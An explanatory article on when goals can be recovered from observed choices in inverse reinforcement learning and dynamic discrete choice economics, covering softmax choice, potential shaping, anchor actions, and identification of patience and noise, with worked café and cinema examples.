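# When goals can be recovered from behaviour, and how experiments and varied choices help

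## What it means to recover a goal from behaviour

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often try to work out what people want by watching what they choose. Ordinary models of choice start from a person's goals and predict behaviour. Recovering a goal means reasoning from the behaviour back to the goal, which is difficult because people with quite different goals can behave in exactly the same way.

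Suppose a woman watches a crime film every Friday for a year. She may like crime films best, she may never have seen a comedy and assume she would hate one, or her town's only cinema may show nothing but crime films on Fridays. All three explanations fit her behaviour, and they would fit another year of the same Fridays equally well. Observing her under different conditions would be more useful. If the cinema adds a comedy and she switches to it, she had been watching crime films for lack of choice. If she stays with crime films, a friend could take her to the comedy once, and her later choices would show whether she had avoided comedies because she had never seen one.

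*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, states the general rule that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options people had, what they knew and what their actions led to. If the observer's model leaves one of these out, its effect on the choice can be mistaken for a preference. For example, someone who watched a crime film because nothing else was on may seem to love crime films.

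### The parts of the model

The standard model for choices that unfold over time is the Markov decision process. A state s is the person's situation (Friday evening, with this week's programme in front of her), and an action a is something she can do there (buy a ticket for the crime film). The dynamics P(s′|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For example, if she watches part one of a two-part film, the next state is, with probability 1, a Friday on which she can follow part two. The states, available actions and dynamics make up the environment. Her policy π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, for example 0.8 for the crime film and 0.2 for the comedy.

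An observer can in principle learn all of this by watching and counting. The reward function is the hidden part. It assigns a number r(s,a) to each situation and action, according to how much she values it: 2 for the crime film, perhaps, and 1 for the comedy. Her patience is hidden too. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead to γᵗ times its size, so with γ = 0.9 a film worth 3 next Friday counts as 2.7 today. What she tries to make large is the expected value of

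r(s₀,a₀) + γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …

The value of a single action, written Q(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of wherever it leads:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′), summing over next states s′.

A perfect optimiser always takes the action with the highest Q. Real people are less regular, and most of the work on this problem assumes softmax choice instead (other names for it are logit, Boltzmann-rational and quantal response):

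π(a|s) = exp(β·Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s,a′)), summing over the available actions a′.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly she favours the better action. If the crime film has a value of 2 and the other film a value of 1, she picks the crime film 50% of the time when β = 0, 73% when β = 1, and 95% when β = 3.

Researchers disagree about what the randomness in this formula represents. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that econometricians usually treat the person as a perfect optimiser who responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a headache or a friend's invitation. If these unseen influences follow a Gumbel distribution, her choice probabilities match the softmax formula exactly. In the machine-learning literature, the person either gains something from mixing her actions or makes mistakes. Choice probabilities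 of this form are consistent with all of these accounts, so we cannot use them to tell which is right. The distinction still affects how we interpret β, because on the econometricians' account a low value does not imply poor judgement.

### Three separate questions

It is easy to run together three things that can go wrong when someone tries to get from π back to r.

A goal is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, under stated assumptions, would leave only one answer. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same policy in the same environment, they give the data exactly the same distribution, so no estimator working from those data can tell them apart. Such reward functions are observationally equivalent. For example, in a softmax choice between a crime film and another film, the log-odds of picking the crime film,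 log(p/(1 − p)), equal β times the difference in value. A log-odds of 1 could therefore mean a difference of 1 and β = 1, or a difference of 2 and β = ½. The viewer could have a mild preference for the crime film and choose carefully, or have a stronger preference and choose less carefully.

Rawat and Rust make a similar point by counting unknowns. With 10 states and 3 actions, a policy contains 20 free numbers, two for each state, because the three action probabilities must sum to one. The reward function alone contains 30, and the person's beliefs about the dynamics contain another 270 if the observer does not already know them. The policy has too few numbers to determine all these unknowns, so the remaining information has to come from another source.

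Efficiency is how little data it takes to get close to an answer that the data can determine. It is usually measured with Fisher information, which is how much can be learned about a parameter from one observation. Formally, Fisher information is the variance of the score, the derivative of the observation's log-probability with respect to the parameter. Information from independent observations adds up, and in large samples the variance of a good estimate is about one divided by the total information.

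Suppose she chooses between two films. Let d be the crime film's value minus the other film's, and let p = 1/(1 + exp(−β·d)) be the probability that she picks the crime film. Let y be 1 if she picks it and 0 if she doesn't. The log-probability of her choice is y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to d is β(y − p). The variance of this derivative, β²p(1 − p), is the Fisher information of one choice about d. With β = 1, it is p(1 − p).

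| Probability of the crime film | Difference in value (β = 1) | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 0.73 | 1.0 | 0.197 | about 510 |
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 0.09 | about 1,110 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | about 10,100 |

A choice that the observer could have predicted gives little information about how strong the preference is. A choice between nearly tied options is about 25 times as informative as one that goes the same way 99% of the time. If the crime film is the only one showing, p equals 1 whatever her tastes are, so her choice gives no information. The problem is then one of identifiability, and observing more Fridays like this won't solve it.

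Research on these two questions has stayed somewhat separate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that identifiability results mainly describe the whole set of rewards that fit the behaviour. Statistical guarantees typically do not cover the two-step method of estimating the policy from demonstrations and then reconstructing a reward from it, where errors in the first step carry over into the second.

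Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed and the true relation between reward and behaviour. Suppose the observer assumes that the woman reads the whole programme, when she actually picks from the top three titles. The model may have a unique answer, and a year of data may let the observer estimate it precisely, but it will still be wrong about her tastes. More data of the same kind will make the observer more confident in the wrong answer without correcting it.

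### Identified up to what

Results in this field usually show that behaviour narrows the reward function to a family of candidates, rather than determining it uniquely. For example, behaviour may determine the reward function up to an added constant, which means that the candidates differ only by a number added everywhere. How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the candidates differ.

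Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the remaining ambiguity about an agent's reward into two kinds. The first, representational unidentifiability, concerns the reward's units and zero point. For example, if four states have rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4, subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. An optimal agent behaves identically under both sets of numbers in every environment. Amin and Singh prove this for any positive rescaling and any added constant, and they treat the resulting functions as the same reward function. They also include rewards that are the same everywhere in this category. Such a reward makes every action optimal, so no experiment on an optimal agent can rule out that it is indifferent to what happens.

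Whether these ambiguities are harmless depends on the model of the person. Amin and Singh assume a perfect optimiser who goes on acting forever. For a softmax chooser with a fixed β, doubling all the rewards changes behaviour: the crime film's share goes from 73% to 88%. The units are arbitrary only if β can shrink to compensate. Total indifference is also easier to rule out, since an indifferent softmax chooser would pick every option equally often. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that shifting the zero point by a constant is harmless only when something fixes or controls the length of the episode. If the woman can go home after any film, adding 5 to the reward of every film would make her stay longer.

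Experimental unidentifiability is the more serious kind, but it can be removed. It arises when two really different goals fit the same experiment. Amin and Singh illustrate it with an agent in a grid of squares separated by walls. From every starting point, the agent takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that a square y is also worth something, though less than x, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations predict the same steps in the original maze. When the experimenter moves the walls, the agent's new route shows that y does have value. In a further maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent settles for y, which gives the experimenter some information about the relative sizes of the two rewards. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely set the dynamics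 can remove this kind of ambiguity with a small number of environments.

Much of the ambiguity left by a single environment is of this experimental kind. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that it arises under softmax choice because the policy depends only on the differences between action values, so raising every action's value in a state by the same amount does not change behaviour. Potential shaping, which adds γ·E[φ(next state)] − φ(current state) to the reward for some function φ, has this effect. Two rewards that differ in this way can lead to different behaviour under other dynamics.

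### Where the question came from

The oldest version comes from economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. The idea was very influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. On Samuelson's definition, a woman who chooses crime films over comedies prefers crime films, even if she avoids comedies only because she has never seen one, and there is nothing more to learn about her preference. Recovering a goal is a problem only for those who think wants are separate from choices and produce them together with beliefs and circumstances.

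Rawat and Rust trace the inverse problem in control theory to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 when a linear control system is optimal, that is, whether there is some cost that a given rule for steering the system minimises. In econometrics, Daniel McFadden developed random utility models for one-off choices in 1973, and Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended the approach to decisions with consequences over time. Rust modelled when Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, would replace a bus engine. The estimation method, the nested fixed point algorithm, searches over possible preferences and solves the whole dynamic problem again for each candidate.

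Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, found that the set is large, and called this degeneracy. To select one, they used a heuristic that favours the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) differs from preference elicitation in economics and psychology mainly because it deals with sequences of decisions, while preference elicitation typically deals with single-step ones.

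### Why a good fit is not enough

Picking one reward from the set by a rule of thumb is harmless while the person stays in the same environment, since every reward in the set predicts the same behaviour there. But people usually want the reward function so they can predict behaviour in a new environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to compute how owners would behave under lower taxes.

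A reward that Rawat and Rust call trivial shows how badly this can go wrong. It sets the estimated reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. With β = 1, this reproduces any observed policy exactly. In the cinema example, suppose the woman attends a festival that lasts two Fridays. On the first, she can see the slow opening part of a crime film, worth −1 to her, or a comedy worth 0. If she has seen the opening part, she gets the second part a week later, worth 3; otherwise she gets a film worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the opening part has a total value of −1 + 2.7 = 1.7, and she picks it 85% of the time. The trivial reward fits that figure exactly, but only by giving the opening part a higher immediate reward than the comedy. If the festival then cancels the second part and shows everyone the film worth 0, she picks the opening part 27% of the time, while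 the trivial reward still predicts 85%.

The same thing happens in engineering. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city driving but fail to separate the drivers' preferences from the way city traffic moves. The car may do well in the city and fail on country roads. They also cite an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a four-legged robot "ant" after training. A method designed to separate the reward from the dynamics allowed the robot to develop a new crawling gait, while a method whose learned reward had the original dynamics mixed into it failed completely. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the difficulty of robustly identifying rewards from demonstrations as their first reason for asking people for feedback interactively.

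Recovered preferences do sometimes predict behaviour under new conditions. Todd and Wolpin (2006) estimated a structural model on the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour changed. Rawat and Rust think we can expect this when the assumptions that single out one reward are at least approximately correct, but they add that such assumptions are hard to verify.

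## What behaviour in a single environment reveals about rewards

Suppose a man spends each day in one of two cafés, A and B. Every evening he decides whether to stay with the same café the next day or switch to the other. A day in A is worth 0 to him and a day in B is worth 1, whatever he decides that evening, and his discount factor γ is 0.5. An observer wants to recover these rewards and can watch him for as long as she likes. She also knows γ, the dynamics and the rule that turns his values into choices, including β, none of which a real observer could take for granted. Even then, she can learn a lot about his reward function but can't determine it exactly.

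### A perfect optimiser reveals a ranking

If the man is a perfect optimiser, he goes to B and stays there. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned behaviour like this into a list of linear inequalities. They assumed that the reward depends only on the state, so actions differ only in where they lead. The observed action π(s) is then optimal if it leads to states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action leads to:

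Σ P(s′|s,π(s))·V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′), for every state s and action a.

Here V(s) is the discounted total reward he collects from state s onwards if he keeps to his observed policy. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition from the definition of an optimal action. The inequalities are linear in the rewards because V is a weighted sum of rewards. In matrix form, V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P holds the transition probabilities under his policy.

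In the café example, call the two daily rewards R_A and R_B. If a man always heads for B, then V(B) = R_B + 0.5·V(B), so V(B) = 2R_B, and V(A) = R_A + 0.5·V(B) = R_A + R_B. Heading for B is optimal if V(B) ≥ V(A), which simplifies to R_B ≥ R_A. The observer therefore learns that he likes B at least as much as A, but not how much more, since R_A and R_B could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 1,000.

The rewards could also be equal. If every day gives a reward of 5 in either café, both states have a value of 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10, and both sides of every inequality equal 10. A constant reward makes the two sides equal in any environment, so it always fits a perfect optimiser. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that there are further degenerate fits when rewards can depend on actions as well as states. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person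 does and 0 for everything else.

### A softmax chooser reveals differences

Now suppose the man has the same rewards but makes softmax choices with β = 1. He still favours B, but not every time, and the observer can learn from how often he goes there. Let V(s) now stand for the value of being in state s when he expects to go on choosing in this noisy way:

V(s) = (1/β)·log Σ exp(β·Q(s,a)), summing over the available actions.

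This is about 1.95 in A and 2.95 in B. Spending tomorrow in B is therefore worth 1 more than spending it in A, or 0.5 after discounting. From either café, he chooses B for the next day with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)) = 0.622.

The observer sees the 0.622 and has to work backwards. With this definition of V, the softmax formula becomes log π(a|s) = β·(Q(s,a) − V(s)). If she compares two actions in the same state, V(s) drops out:

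Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) = (1/β)·log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)).

Her data give log(0.622/0.378) = 0.5, so she has recovered the exact difference in value between going to B and going to A. Econometricians call this step the Hotz–Miller inversion.

She still needs to split each action's value into the part he gets now and the part he expects later. Substituting the definition of Q and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′).

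V is the only unknown on the right-hand side. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function, and a softmax chooser with that reward function behaves exactly as observed. The observed choices therefore contain no information about V, which leaves one unknown number per state.

This agrees with the parameter count in Rawat and Rust, where the policy has one fewer free parameter per state than the reward function. The café example has four rewards and two free probabilities, and the two missing numbers are V(A) and V(B).

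### The rewards that fit differ by potential shaping

Replacing V with V − φ changes r(s,a) by γ·E[φ(next state)] − φ(current state). This change is potential shaping, and φ can be any function of the state because V can be. The rewards that fit a softmax chooser in one environment are therefore exactly those that potential shaping can produce from the true reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, credits the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar with the equivalent 2002 result for dynamic discrete choice.

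Take φ(A) = 0 and φ(B) = 2 in the café example.

| Evening decision | True reward | Added by shaping | Rival reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 0.5·0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B | 0 | 0.5·2 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0.5·2 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Switch from B to A | 1 | 0.5·0 − 2 = −2 | −1 |

The rival reward describes a different man, who doesn't care which café he is in but enjoys moving to B and dislikes leaving it. Being in A has a value of 1.95 and being in B only 0.95, since someone already in B can't enjoy moving there. When he is in A, switching gives him 1 more reward than staying but takes him to a state worth 1 less, or 0.5 less after discounting, so switching has a net advantage of 0.5. When he is in B, staying avoids a loss of 1 but gives up the same 0.5 in discounted future value, so staying also has a net advantage of 0.5. He therefore chooses B with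 probability 0.622 from either café, just as the first man does.

In its better-known form, potential shaping adds a bonus of γ·φ(s′) − φ(s) to each transition that actually happens. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment. The rival reward instead adds the average bonus, calculated from the current dynamics, to the decision. It would still give 1 for a decision to switch from A even if switching stopped working. The two café rewards are therefore equivalent only while the dynamics stay the same.

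Some algorithms implicitly choose one member of the family. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods assign each sequence of states and actions a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the transition probabilities. This in effect treats V as constant, which would be right for a person who ignored the future. In the café example with V = 0, the inferred reward is −0.47 for choosing B and −0.97 for choosing A, which is again the "trivial" log-probability reward.

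### Fixing the reward of one action

The missing numbers could come from another environment, since Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. An observer with only one environment has to make an assumption instead.

Econometricians usually assume they know the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action. Kang explains that in Rust's model of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the cost of replacement is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of serialised fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading, which has a reward of 0 and no further consequences.

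If a_s is the anchor action in state s, the formula for the reward turns into an equation for V alone:

V(s) = r(s,a_s) + γ·Σ P(s′|s,a_s)·V(s′) − (1/β)·log π(a_s|s).

Each state has one such equation, and because γ is below 1 the equations have exactly one solution. Suppose the observer knows that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B. She solves V(A) = 0 + 0.5·V(A) + 0.974 and V(B) = 1 + 0.5·V(B) + 0.474, and gets 1.95 and 2.95. The formula then gives her the true rewards for switching, which are 0 from A and 1 from B.

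But she might reasonably have assumed that staying put has a reward of 0 in both cafés, since it is a way of doing nothing. Her second equation would then be V(B) = 0.5·V(B) + 0.474, which gives V(B) = 0.95. She would infer a reward of 1 for switching from A and −1 for switching from B. This is the rival reward, which fits his behaviour perfectly.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and Kang's description helps to explain why. Since every possible policy is consistent with some anchored reward, no choice data from this environment could show that the anchor was wrong. The observer has to justify it with other evidence, such as an invoice for a new engine. A variant that Rawat and Rust attribute to van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assumes a known policy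 whose expected reward is zero in every state. This assumption also supplies one fact per state, and choices can't test it either.

### Assuming that only the state matters

The observer could instead assume that the man's reward depends only on which café he is in. Any difference in value between his actions must then come from where they lead:

(1/β)·log(π(a|s)/π(a′|s)) = γ·Σ [P(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a′)]·V(s′).

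From A, the equation is 0.5 = 0.5·(V(B) − V(A)), so the value of B is 1 higher than that of A, and the equation from B gives the same result. The observer can conclude that the reward for a day in B is exactly 1 higher than for a day in A, which is the true reward up to a constant. The rival reward is ruled out because it gives different amounts for staying and switching.

Unlike an anchor, this assumption can conflict with the data. If the effort of each switch also lowered his reward by 0.2, his log-odds of choosing B would be 0.4 higher from B than from A. No single gap between V(B) and V(A) would satisfy both equations, so the observer would know that his actions affected his reward. But the assumption can fit the data and still be false. If the man really had the rival reward, his choices would fit the assumption too, and the observer would wrongly conclude that he liked being in B.

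Even with this assumption, whether the reward can be recovered depends on the dynamics. Cao and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant only if no function V of the state, other than a constant, has the same expected next value for every action in each state. For deterministic dynamics, they show that this means every pair of states must be connected by a chain of links, where two states are linked if a person can reach both in one step from the same state.

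The condition fails for a woman who spends every Friday at one of several cinemas and every Saturday at one of several restaurants, if these are the only days in the model. Her choices compare one cinema with another and one restaurant with another, but never a cinema with a restaurant. With γ = 0.9, we could add 0.9 to the reward of every cinema and subtract 1 from the reward of every restaurant without changing her choices.

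These conditions help explain when adversarial IRL, the method behind the crawling robot ant, can separate a reward from the dynamics. It trains a classifier to tell a person's transitions from those of an artificial agent, using a score of the form g(s) + γ·h(s′) − h(s), in which g is meant to be the reward and h absorbs any shaping. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, the score equals log π(a|s), which is the same information that the log-odds already provide. g is unique because it is assumed to depend only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic and the graph is connected. If g may also depend on the action, all the shaped rewards fit again. Rawat and Rust add that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up.

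### Assuming that the reward stays the same until a deadline

Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow the reward to depend on the action. Cao and colleagues describe their setting as one where the reward stays the same over time and the person faces a deadline, after which nothing has any value. For deterministic dynamics, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions on the environment for the reward to be unique, and give efficient algorithms for checking them. Rawat and Rust summarise the conditions as requiring the graph of possible moves to be coverable and aperiodic. Roughly, the person must be able to reach every state in time, and must not be locked into a fixed rotation like the woman with her cinemas and restaurants.

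Cao and colleagues extend the result to random dynamics and to any known final payoff. One of their sufficient conditions is easy to check. If the person can stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough. In the café example d is 1, so two evenings are enough.

Suppose that both cafés close for good after the second evening. On the first evening, the two rewards still give the same prediction, 0.622 for B. They give different predictions on the second evening because no later evenings follow, so the choice depends only on the immediate reward. The man with the true reward gains nothing from either decision and chooses each half the time. The man with the rival reward still enjoys deciding to move to B, so if he is in A he switches 73% of the time.

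This depends on what the observer believes about the time after the deadline. If she thought that ending in B carried a final payoff of −2, the rival reward would again fit both evenings exactly. She also needs to see both evenings repeated many times, because she sees only one last decision per evening.

### Preferring the simplest reward

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change over time. This makes the problem harder, because V can now be anything at every time step. They propose two ways to choose among the rewards that fit. The first, a sparsity rule, is to pick a reward that changes as few times as possible. Their algorithm finds one exactly by working backwards from the deadline and extending each period for as long as a single reward can explain it. The second, a low-rank rule, is to look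 for a reward that combines as few underlying features as possible, such as closeness to home and to water. Finding the minimum exactly is hard, so they solve an easier approximation.

They tested the sparsity rule on a 5 × 5 grid over 50 time steps, with rewards that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. It did equally well with 8 million observed trajectories, but found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. Noise in the estimated policy makes more rewards acceptable, and the rule then selects one that is too simple.

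For the low-rank rule, they checked whether the recovered reward could predict behaviour in two grids with altered dynamics. They scored each prediction by the average log-likelihood of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so higher scores are better.

| Source of the prediction | Grid with barriers | Grid with "sticky" squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
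| Old policy, reused unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Earlier method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Standard method with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward did nearly as well as the true one in both grids. In the grid with barriers, both older IRL methods did worse than assuming the agent would behave as before. However, Shehab and colleagues built the true reward from two features, so it was the kind of reward their rule was designed to find. They don't prove that the simplest reward is the true one, or that there is only one simplest reward.

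The café example shows that choosing the simplest reward can still leave a tie. The observer could look for the reward with the fewest non-zero entries, which is a different form of sparsity from the one Shehab and colleagues use. Six of the rewards that fit tie for the fewest, with two non-zero entries each, and they include both the true reward and the rival.

### What the observer can know without a unique reward

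Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to use the reward for. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) describe each source of data by its invariances, the changes to the reward that would leave the data unchanged. They describe each use of a reward in the same way, by the changes that would leave the result unchanged. A source is good enough for a use if every change to the reward that leaves the data unchanged also leaves the result unchanged.

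| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
| --- | --- |
| Action values Q | Redistributing an action's reward among its possible outcomes |
| A softmax policy | The same, and potential shaping |
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events from the start | Potential shaping with equal φ in all starting states, and changes to transitions that can't be reached |
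| Noisy comparisons of any two fragments of events | Only changes to transitions that can't happen |

The entry for a softmax policy holds whether the person expects to go on choosing noisily, as the man in the cafés does, or values each action as if all later choices would be perfect. Skalse and colleagues prove that both versions of the model leave the same ambiguity about the reward.

By this standard, softmax choices are enough to find the best policy in the same environment, since shaping never changes which actions are optimal. An assistant booking a café for the man would choose B whether it used the true reward or the rival. Skalse and colleagues also prove that two sources together narrow the set of rewards further than either does alone when each can detect changes to the reward that the other misses. In a fixed environment, most of the sources they studied miss similar changes,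 which limits how much combining them can help.

Using the reward in a new environment is riskier. The first row of the table arises because Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action. Suppose that buying a cheap ticket leads to a good seat half the time and has an average reward of 1. The good seat could be worth 2 and the bad one 0, or they could be worth 100 and −98. If the cinema changes its seating so that 90% of cheap tickets lead to good seats, the average becomes 1.8 in the first case and 80.2 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, rewards that fit the old data equally well can give that action any average reward in the new environment. If the reward depends only on the state and action, this problem disappears, but potential shaping remains.

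Some predictions about new conditions are still the same for every reward that fits the observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite results by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that let economists predict the effects of some policy changes without knowing the reward. Potential shaping gives one example. If two rewards differ by shaping and we add the same known payment to both, they still differ by the same shaping, so their predictions still match as long as the dynamics don't change.

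Suppose someone pays the man 1 for each evening he decides to stay in A. With the true reward, his probability of switching from A falls from 62% to 31%, and his probability of staying in B falls from 62% to 55%. The rival reward gives exactly the same figures, so an economist with the wrong anchor could still predict the effect of this payment correctly. The economist could also predict the effect of a known rise in the price of a bus engine, if buses wore out as before and the economist knew how much the extra cost mattered to the superintendent in units of reward.

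But the size of the payment has to be known. If a tax instead halved his gain or loss from switching, he would switch from A 60% of the time under the true reward and 56% under the rival, because the two rewards assign different values to switching.

His choices likewise determine some conclusions about how well off he is but not others. The payment for staying in A raises the value of being there by 0.80 under either reward, because φ is the same before and after and cancels out. But before the payment, he is better off in B by 1 under the true reward and better off in A by 1 under the rival. A planner deciding which café to keep open could not tell from his choices alone.

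When the dynamics change and no further data are available, the observer needs another rule for choosing a prediction. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts the existing rules into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits the behaviour, with no guarantee that it is close to the true one, and this often fails in experiments. Others choose the policy whose largest possible loss is smallest, which can be too cautious. The rest average over the rewards that fit, so the result depends on how those rewards are weighted.

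Lazzati and Metelli show that weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that avoid this, and derive a formula for the resulting average reward. Their rule gives the observer a single prediction and a clear reason for it, but the man would have made the same choices even if his true reward had been far from the average.

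## Recovering patience, beliefs and noise along with rewards

The observer in the café example knew how patient the man was, how noisily he chose and what he expected each decision to lead to. A real observer has to recover these human parameters from the same choices as the rewards. Suppose she still assumes that his reward depends only on which café he is in, but knows nothing else about him. He believes that if he decides on B he will find a seat there with probability q, and that if B is full he will end up in A. Both cafés leave him with the same options for the next day, so being in B is worth exactly r_B − r_A more to him than being in A. His log-odds of choosing B are therefore

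β · γ · q · (r_B − r_A).

She observes log-odds of 0.5 from either café. Four quite different men would produce this figure.

| | β | γ | Believed chance of a seat in B (q) | Extra reward for a day in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original man | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| A noisier man | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| A less patient man | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| A more pessimistic man | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

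Each of them chooses B 62% of the time, so she needs different evidence for each parameter.

### Noise and the strength of preferences

The noisier man likes B twice as much as the original man but chooses half as sharply. As with the choice between two films, we can recover only the product of β and the rewards from their choices. This ambiguity remains when choices unfold over time, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves β·Q unchanged for every action. Changing the dynamics doesn't help, because the two men would still behave identically in the new environment.

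Researchers usually deal with this by choosing a unit. Kang, for example, sets the scale of the noise to 1 in both the econometric and machine-learning models of softmax choice when he proves them equivalent. The recovered rewards are then measured in units of the person's own noise.

This is harmless for predicting what one person will do, as long as his β stays the same. It becomes a problem when β changes, perhaps because he is tired or has more time to think, and when we compare people. If the estimated reward for a day in B is 1 for one man and 2 for another, the second man may like B more, or he may just choose more carefully.

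A known difference in reward would let us tell the two men apart. Suppose someone pays each man £1 for every evening he decides to stay in A, and £1 is worth one unit of reward to both. The original man's probability of switching from A falls to 31%, as before, while the noisier man's falls only to 47%. But if £1 is worth two units to the noisier man, his probability also falls to 31%, and we again can't tell them apart.

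So the payment shows how many pounds a day in B is worth to each man, which is often all that an economist needs. To get β itself, the observer also has to assume how much a pound is worth to each man, an assumption that is doubtful when one is rich and the other is poor.

### Why choices don't reveal patience

The less patient man also likes B twice as much as the original man does, but tomorrow counts half as much for him. In general, even with an anchor action in each state, the observer can pick any γ from 0 up to 1, and exactly one reward function will reproduce the observed choices perfectly, so no amount of data on the same choices could count against the γ she picked. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, trace this result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

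Many researchers set γ to a plausible value, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord object that this often lacks an economic justification, since estimated discount factors vary a lot across populations and kinds of choice.

An exclusion restriction can help separate patience from rewards. The observer looks for something that changes a person's future prospects without changing the present reward of an action. If she responds to it, she must care about the future.

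Suppose a café gives customers a stamp for each coffee, and two stamps earn a voucher for a free cake the next day. The scheme ends tomorrow. If a woman with one stamp buys a coffee today, she gets the voucher, while a woman with no stamps gains nothing for tomorrow by buying one. The exclusion restriction is that today's coffee is equally enjoyable in both cases.

The observer first needs to work out what the voucher is worth from tomorrow's choices. Staying at home has a reward of 0 and nothing follows it, so β times the value of tomorrow is minus the logarithm of the probability of staying at home. If the woman stays at home 50% of the time without a voucher and 20% of the time with one, β times the value of tomorrow is 0.69 without the voucher and 1.61 with it, a difference of 0.92.

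The observer then looks at the woman's choices today. If she buys a coffee 50% of the time with no stamps and 69.5% of the time with one stamp, her log-odds of buying rise from 0 to 0.82. This rise equals γ times 0.92, so γ is 0.9. The observer doesn't need to know β, because it multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels out.

The estimate is only as good as the restriction. If the woman enjoys filling up her card, the observer will mistake this for patience.

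### Exclusion restrictions in practice

Abbring and Daljord describe a study of petrol stations by Rossi (2018) that resembles the stamp example. Drivers collected points towards rewards and bought petrol more often as they got closer to a reward. Rossi assumed that a tank of petrol is worth the same however many points a driver has, so the increase in purchases carries information about γ.

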